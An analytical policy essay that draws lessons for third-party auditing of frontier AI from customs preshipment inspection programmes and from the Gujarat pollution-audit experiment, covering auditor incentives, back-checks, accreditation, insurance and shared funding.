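The ICSID tribunal had no evidence that Philippine customs was unhappy with SGS overall. It thought the main reason for ending SGS's work was a change to the WTO's valuation rules, under which customs normally charges duty on the price the importer actually paid. Under the last extension, which ran three months, SGS was to help customs apply those rules, so customs apparently still wanted help five years after the exit plan began. This doesn't show that the plan failed, because the rules were new to customs.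 Without comparable figures for clearance times, we can't say that the Philippine exit went more smoothly than Indonesia's.

### Did outsourcing leave customs weaker?

Rome argues that a country can become "addicted" to preshipment inspection if it doesn't train its officers and improve its ports in the meantime. Officers get little practice at valuing goods when a company does it for them, and practice seems to matter. In the unnamed African country that Chalendard studied, customs was better at detecting low prices for goods it had seen often. The company may also keep the price data and the contacts with suppliers, in which case customs loses both when the contract ends.

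The argument for inspection is that it gives a government time to train honest valuers. A company can start checking invoices within months, while the training takes years, and the extra duty collected can help pay for it. Rome also makes this argument, calling inspection a "stepping stone", and criticizes Indonesia for not using its twelve years of inspection to prepare customs to take the work back. The PSI Agreement put no pressure on governments to prepare, because it set no deadline for ending inspection.

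Indonesia's customs department was already corrupt and slow before SGS arrived, so its difficulties in 1997 don't prove that outsourcing had weakened it. They do show that twelve years of outsourced inspection had not been enough to fix it.

Some contracts required the inspection company to pass on its skills to customs. In the Philippines, SGS had to run training courses, provide equipment and consultants, and set up a customs library with price data and trade publications from the 20 leading exporting countries, all at no extra charge. Paraguay's contract required SGS to teach customs officers its techniques, so as to create a body of valuation specialists, and to help build a database from its inspection certificates.

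It is unclear how much the officers learned. SGS said it had invested more than $14 million in modernizing Philippine customs. That could pay for a lot of training, but it was only about 2% of what the company invoiced.

SGS also had little reason to train customs officers well. Its Philippine invoices averaged about $85 million a year, and they would stop once customs could manage alone. The contract paid for every inspection but included training at no charge, so SGS had an incentive to inspect thoroughly and train slowly. SGS might still have trained officers conscientiously, perhaps to win renewal or other business.

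### The WTO's ban on required inspection

Article 10.5 of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, forbids members to require preshipment inspection for customs valuation or tariff classification. The earlier PSI Agreement had allowed such requirements. Under the ban, a government cannot make an importer of machinery get a company's opinion on the price before the goods leave the exporting country. Developing countries could postpone some of the Trade Facilitation Agreement's obligations and make others conditional on receiving help, so the ban did not apply everywhere at once.

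The article leaves several kinds of inspection alone:

- Governments may still require companies to check quality and quantity before shipment, though the article encourages them not to add new requirements.
- Health inspections of food, plants and animals can continue.
- Importers may pay for an inspection voluntarily.
- The ban covers only inspection before shipment, so a government can hire a company to advise customs after the goods arrive.

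The last exception matters most for customs' independence. In Madagascar, for example, GasyNet advises customs on valuation. Customs officers make the final decision, but they still depend on an outside company for much the same information as under preshipment inspection. A government can therefore comply with Article 10.5 without learning to value imports itself.

The companies have also moved into work that the ban doesn't affect, such as certifying that products meet the importing country's technical standards. Some countries, including Cambodia and Pakistan, still use preshipment inspection. In 2008 Indonesia brought back inspection in the exporting country for certain goods, including electronics, clothing and toys, but not to value them for duty. A complete list of such countries is hard to draw up because governments' official notifications are out of date.

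### Who will know how to audit AI?

A government that relies on private AI auditors could, like Indonesia, be unable to do the work itself when it wants to take it back. It might not even be able to tell whether the auditors are competent.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made an early case for building public expertise. They studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where:

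- the risks were uncertain;
- outsiders could suffer serious harm;
- checking a company's claims was expensive;
- the auditor needed sensitive information.

In aviation, for example, public officials help design the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public officials oversee the auditors.

Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially "white-box" tests, in which the auditor can examine a model's internal workings. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Private firms could do more of the "black-box" testing, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and could audit a developer's security and management. They expected public bodies to do more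 of the work when there are few developers and the risks are high, but a large volume of audits would make private firms necessary.

An obvious weakness of the study, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that it describes who audits in each industry without measuring whether the audits work. Public officials may be heavily involved in aviation because that makes flying safer, or because governments have always done it that way. They also call their staffing estimates rough. Their argument is still persuasive for audits that involve secret information, because a developer is more likely to object to a commercial auditor, which may also work for its rivals, than to a public official.

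Government AI institutes have grown since then, but some were still small by this standard in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had around 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had about 125 people in all, many of them working on other things. The British institute had no legal right to demand access to models. Both it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test them.

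The AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. If the office appoints experts, it is in a similar position to a finance ministry that hired SGS, and needs enough skilled staff of its own to question their findings.

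How much officials learn from private audits will depend on what they can see. Illinois officials could read a redacted report every year without learning how to test a model. A capable federal team could learn more about the auditor's methods from the full reports and supporting materials available under the FRONTIER Act.

Officials would learn more by taking part in audits. Suppose ten officials joined audit teams every year, two at each of five developers. After three years, if all ten stayed, each would have worked on three audits. Some would probably leave for better-paid jobs at the auditors or developers, so the state would need to keep training replacements.

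A state that hired auditors could also require them to hand over their test questions, software and results at the end of the contract, as Paraguay required SGS to help build a customs database. AI tests go out of date quickly, so the collection would soon lose much of its value unless officials could write new tests.

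## Ways to check the inspector and change its incentives

An auditor has a financial reason to report honestly when the penalty it can expect for a false report is larger than the business it gains by being lenient:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the false report, *L* is what the auditor then loses, and *G* is what it gains from leniency. A government can raise *p* by checking more often, raise *L* with fines or the loss of a licence, or lower *G* by not letting the assessed party choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence that this works is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that combined such changes and cut false reports by about 80%.

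### When honesty pays

Suppose an AI auditor expects to lose $1 million in future work if it criticizes a developer. It could also save $300,000 by skipping its hardest tests. If someone detects a false report, the auditor will lose $5 million in fines and other clients. Leniency then pays unless the chance of detection is at least 26%. The table starts from a 10% chance and shows what different remedies would change. (All the figures are invented.)

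| | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Gain from leniency | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10% | $5m | $0.5m | $1.3m | No |
| A second team repeats some tests | 30% | $5m | $1.5m | $1.3m | Yes |
| Larger fines, or loss of a valuable licence | 10% | $15m | $1.5m | $1.3m | Yes |
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | 10% | $5m | $0.5m | $0.3m | Yes |
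| Someone else assigns and pays, but hardly anyone checks | 2% | $5m | $0.1m | $0.3m | No |

In the last row, the auditor no longer needs to please the developer, but it can still save money by not doing the work. Checking the auditor's work without penalties also fails. Chalendard and colleagues found that customs officers in Madagascar who knew that auditors would review their decisions detected no more fraud than before, and few of the officers expected any punishment.

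A penalty also can't take more from an audit firm than the firm is worth. If a firm worth $5 million owed $15 million, its owners would let it go bankrupt. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors have far less capital than AI developers, and they suggest a limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. This would keep more auditors in the market, but it would also reduce *L* for an auditor whose leniency looks like an honest mistake.

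### Comparing inspection reports with duty collected

The simplest check was to match each inspection report with the duty that customs later collected. The table shows four invented shipments, all subject to a 20% tariff.

| Shipment | Value on inspection report | Duty implied | Duty collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $10,000 | No customs record |
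| D | No report | Unknown | $3,000 |

An official would ask why customs charged $8,000 too little on shipment B. The officer may have taken a bribe, or the importer may have had an exemption or good evidence for a lower price. Shipment C might still be at sea, or someone might have smuggled it in. Shipment D might contain an exempt product, or its importer might have avoided inspection.

This comparison takes little work, because the government already has both sets of records. But it mainly tests customs. If the importer of shipment B had bribed the inspection company to write $60,000 on the report, customs would have charged $12,000 and the two records would have agreed. To catch the company, the government needs separate evidence of the price, such as the manufacturer's figure that Bangladeshi investigators got for the Hummers.

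A regulator could similarly compare the problems in each AI audit report with the changes the developer made afterwards. This would show which findings the developer had ignored, but not which problems the auditor had missed or left out.

### Making customs and the company check each other

A government can also use customs to check the inspection company. Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi (2012) study this in *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs* with a hierarchical agency model, in which a government relies on a supervisor, knowing that the supervisor might side with whoever is being supervised. Here the government has two supervisors, customs and the inspection company, and must decide how to use them and what to do when their reports conflict.

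A second supervisor can help in the case of the $100,000 machinery shipment, where the importer saves $8,000 if both supervisors accept the false invoice of $60,000. Suppose the government orders a third inspection whenever their reports differ, then transfers $5,000 from the supervisor who was wrong to the one who was right.

If the company takes a bribe, the customs officer can earn $5,000 by reporting the true value, so the importer has to pay the officer at least that much to keep quiet. The company needs at least $5,000 for the same reason. The two bribes would cost $10,000, which is more than the importer saves. (This is a simplified illustration, not a calculation from the published model.)

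Collusion defeats the arrangement in several situations:

- **The reward is too small.** If it were only $3,000, the importer could buy both supervisors for a little over $6,000 and still come out ahead. In this example, the reward has to be more than half the duty at stake.
- **The supervisors share their income.** One supervisor's reward is the other's penalty, so together they gain nothing by exposing each other. Any bribe is then worth taking.
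- **The importer can also bribe the third inspector.** Neither supervisor can then count on a reward for telling the truth.

The supervisors also need to work separately from the inspection company. A customs officer who sees the company's figure first can copy it, which makes the two reports agree without making either more reliable. Customs could avoid this by having officers value a random sample of shipments before they see the company's reports.

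In the 2011 working-paper version of *Mutual Supervision in Preshipment Inspection Programs*, Dequiedt and colleagues also argued that it is inconsistent to use inspection both to fight corruption and to modernize customs. One likely reason is that customs officers and the inspection company check each other best as rivals, but officers learn most by working closely with the company.

Two AI auditors could test the same model separately, and a regulator could investigate any disagreements. But if both hoped for more work from the developer, each would have a reason to overlook the same problems. A private auditor and a government institute would be a better pair, because the developer would pay only the auditor.

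### Random assignment in Madagascar

Choosing the inspector at random should make bribery harder, because an importer can't know in advance whom to pay. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, the customs computer was supposed to give each new declaration to the officer with the fewest pending. *Corruption in Customs* presents strong evidence that staff manipulated this system, then bypassed the outside body that replaced it.

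The port had about 16 officers at a time and some 46 regular brokers, who handle customs paperwork for importers. Under random assignment, an officer who processed 10% of all declarations should have processed roughly 10% of each broker's. If the officer instead processed 40 of one broker's 100 declarations, the "excess interaction share" would be 30 percentage points. Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10% of declarations involved an officer and a broker who dealt with each other significantly more often than random assignment would explain.

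These declarations carried higher tax rates and had higher risk scores, yet officers treated them more leniently. For each ten-point increase in the excess share, officers cleared the goods about 20% faster. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8%. The researchers estimate that the suspicious declarations would have yielded 26% more tax without the scheme, which would have raised the port's total by 3%.

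In a typical half-year, two officers accounted for 55% of the losses. The officers most involved in the scheme got the most valuable declarations, and another officer complained, "I never get the good declarations." Those valuable declarations brought in more tax each, even after the officers let importers underpay, so the officers most involved could look like top performers.

On 18 November 2017, customs gave GasyNet, the company that already advised it on prices, the job of assigning officers to declarations. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared but returned about four months later. Customs IT staff had learned to switch off the automatic notice GasyNet received for each new declaration. GasyNet couldn't assign a declaration it didn't know about, so customs staff could send it to the officer they wanted.

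The staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (about 7%). Some of these were probably innocent, because the staff switched off the messages for a period and so withheld everything that brokers filed during it. But 36% of the withheld declarations went to officers who already dealt with the same broker suspiciously often. The researchers estimate that the port would have collected 2.6% more tax without this new manipulation, so most of the original loss seems to have returned, though the estimates of both losses are rough.

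Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, a few officers still dealt with some brokers unusually often by chance, but they didn't clear those brokers' goods any faster or report less fraud. Officers therefore probably hadn't favoured certain brokers merely because they knew them well.

GasyNet found the withheld declarations by comparing its own daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Better computer systems eventually stopped the practice. We can't credit random assignment with all of the first improvement, because customs also punished some officers and suspended the head of its IT department. Random assignment doesn't stop an importer from finding out which officer was assigned and then bribing them, and the study's method can't detect such bribes.

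A regulator that chose AI auditors at random could still have the same problem with missing cases, because the developer might show the auditor four models and leave out a fifth that it used only internally. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a developer has used with the models it has declared, which is much like comparing GasyNet's two lists. They also suggest checking random samples of the developer's logs and paying rewards to whistleblowers. But they don't think auditors can yet rule out serious deception by a developer, partly because records of computing use are hard to verify.

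### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues set out to improve this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator.

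The system already had some safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so at least some auditors were probably inventing them.

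The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying an average of 24,000.
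- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the auditors' clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

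Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
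| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had evidently been choosing figures that would pass without looking too good. The new system greatly reduced this practice but didn't end it.

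Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, so its effect didn't come only from attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

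This average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to keep the high readings, because other samples from the same plants were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions in pollution, which makes sense because an honest report was much more likely to bring them a severe penalty. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced closure or disconnection from their utilities in under 10% of cases, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced these measures in over 70%.

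### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No similar jump occurred in the ordinary system. But the researchers didn't randomly choose who received the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time.

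Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Auditors who received higher pay without back-checks could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still have attracted customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors too little money to do the work. The honesty condition supports a similar conclusion, because reducing the gain from leniency helps little if nobody would notice a false report.

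The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these figures tentative, partly because they counted only part of the plants' costs of reducing pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and plants and auditors might later have learned to bribe the back-checkers, much as customs staff in Madagascar found ways around GasyNet after about four months.

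### How far Gujarat is a guide to AI

The ordinary system in Gujarat had the same central weakness as Illinois's SB 315, because the assessed company chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat also limited auditors to three consecutive years, a rule that SB 315 lacks. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence about AI auditing than most of the customs record, in which inspectors usually worked for governments. It suggests that rules against false reports are not enough when the auditor depends on the assessed company for work and hardly anyone repeats the auditor's tests.

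But pollution is much easier to check than AI safety. Two honest teams that measure the same chimney should get similar results. An AI back-checker could repeat some tests fairly well, for instance by asking the same saved version of a model 200 times for help with a weapon. But honest experts could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. Paying auditors to agree with the back-checker on such a question might just teach them to guess its opinion.

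There are also far fewer AI developers, so a 20% back-check of five yearly audits would cover only one. A regulator would do better to repeat 20% of the work in every audit. If an auditor made 200 findings and falsified 10, a random sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the false ones. If the auditor falsified only the most important finding, the chance would be 20%, so the back-checker should always repeat the few tests that matter most.

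Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and each visit took about a day. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A three-year assignment that the developer couldn't end early would spread that cost and still remove the auditor's need to win renewal.

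Finally, Gujarat's regulator imposed serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. SB 315's penalties are tiny for a large AI developer. Honest audits might still embarrass a developer or persuade customers to leave, but Gujarat is weak evidence that such audits would make AI safer without larger consequences.

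### Limits on auditors' financial ties

*Frontier AI Auditing* is one of the most detailed proposals for private audits of AI. Its contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, which have an interest in a larger role for outside auditors. But the paper also recommends rules that would make the auditors' business harder.

Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor should not own shares in the developer, though other team members could if they disclosed them. Audit firms should separate audits from consulting, and people who move between auditors and developers should have to wait before working on the other side. A firm should also avoid earning a large part of its income from one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of yearly fees.

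The income limit would be hard to apply to AI auditing. A firm that earned equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and at least eleven to stay below 10%. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit because it has thousands of other clients, but a firm that specializes in dangerous AI capabilities might not. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in this field.

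The strongest objection to these rules is that they could exclude too many of the people qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Many other experts have recently worked for developers or own shares in them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. If 300 people were qualified to work on audits and the rules excluded a third of them, the remaining 200 would have less time for each developer.

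Brundage and colleagues propose letting a developer's recent former employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This is a sensible compromise if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. Otherwise, the former employees would in effect conduct the audit and the lead auditor would just sign it.

AI tools might also reduce the shortage by running tests and reading documents. But if the best tool for auditing a developer is that developer's own model, the auditor will need another way to check important results.

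None of these rules would stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticizes it. Brundage and colleagues recognized this and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the developer. The main American schemes of 2026 have instead let developers choose and pay their auditors.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would set standards and inspect auditors' work, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete for technical staff.

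Such a body would raise both the chance of detection and the loss that follows. Its most useful power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In a hypothetical year with ten audits at $2 million each, repeating two would cost $4 million, plus the body's other expenses. Developers with more than $500 million each in yearly revenue could easily pay that between them.

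Staffing the body would be harder than funding it. It would need experts at least as good as the auditors it inspected, and hiring them would leave fewer to carry out audits. Developers could also object that a second team gives someone another chance to steal their secrets. The body could limit both problems by repeating selected tests instead of whole audits, and doing so at the developer's premises.

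Capture is another risk, because the body would regulate a small industry where everyone knows each other. Brundage and colleagues propose filling a significant share of its board with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint members. This would make it harder for one company or government to control the board, but disagreements between governments could leave the board unable to act.

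American accounting also shows how hard it is to change who hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the reforms after Enron didn't include this, and companies continued to hire their own auditors under the new board's supervision. An AI version of this arrangement would probably make careless auditing riskier without making critical auditing good for business.

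### Accreditation on the European model

European product law shows what accreditation might look like. A manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body" before selling many medical devices in the EU. The notified body is usually a private company. A national authority approves and supervises it, checks its competence and independence, and can withdraw the approval. The manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so the system resembles the customs programmes in which importers chose from an approved list.

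Brundage and colleagues propose similar accreditation for AI, with a basic qualification and extra ones for specialities such as biosecurity. People without a qualification could still do limited technical work. The proposal also includes training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills. Accreditation would keep out plainly unqualified firms and give auditors a valuable status to lose. The direct costs would be modest, mainly exams, training and reviews of each firm's methods.

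The main objection is that an accredited auditor can still miss what its client hides. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The manufacturer knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland said it was a victim of the deception. The EU later required notified bodies to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years. AI auditors could similarly ask for randomly chosen logs without warning.

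Stricter accreditation can also worsen a shortage of auditors. In 2023, the EU gave makers of many older medical devices several more years to get new certificates, partly because too few notified bodies were available. If a law required every large AI developer to use an accredited auditor before enough auditors existed, the regulator would have to delay the requirement, accept weaker auditors or stop developers from releasing models. Developers would have good reason to expect a delay or weaker auditors.

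### Insurers and common funds

AI Frontiers proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money from a bad assessment. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is 0.5%, which makes its expected loss $5 million a year. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the insurer could sensibly spend $2 million on an audit that would reveal the difference. The insurer would want its auditor to find problems, because it could then raise the premium or demand better precautions.

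The developer would pay for this through its premium, which would have to cover the $5 million or $10 million in expected claims, the audit, and the insurer's other costs and profit. A large developer could afford this, but a smaller one might not. Insurance would also do little if another law protected the developer from lawsuits, because the insurer would have few claims to pay.

Rare disasters are the strongest objection to relying on insurers. If the yearly chance of a claim is 0.5%, there is a 95% chance of no claim in ten years. An insurer that charges too little and skips the audit would probably look successful the whole time. It also has no financial reason to worry about damage above its policy limit. With a $1 billion limit, it would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $1 billion one.

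Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more useful for ordinary harm from the use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Some insurers have started trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. A government could require cover anyway, but insurers might refuse to sell it or ask the state to pay for the largest losses. If the state agreed to pay, taxpayers would carry the risk that most needed careful auditing.

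A common fund would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues list such a fund among several possible payment systems but don't recommend any, because there is little evidence about which works best. If the audited developers had $50 billion in combined yearly revenue, a levy of 0.04% would raise $20 million, enough for ten audits at $2 million each. A public body could assign the auditors, who would then have little to gain from being lenient.

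Developers would reasonably object to giving their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, especially one that also worked for a rival. The public body could offer three names and let the developer reject one for a stated reason. It shouldn't allow unlimited rejections, because auditors would soon learn which kinds of report got them rejected.

The larger risk is that the body running the fund will favour friendly auditors. Publishing the random draw and letting a separate body order the back-checks would make favouritism harder to hide. The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether such a system could survive years of political pressure.
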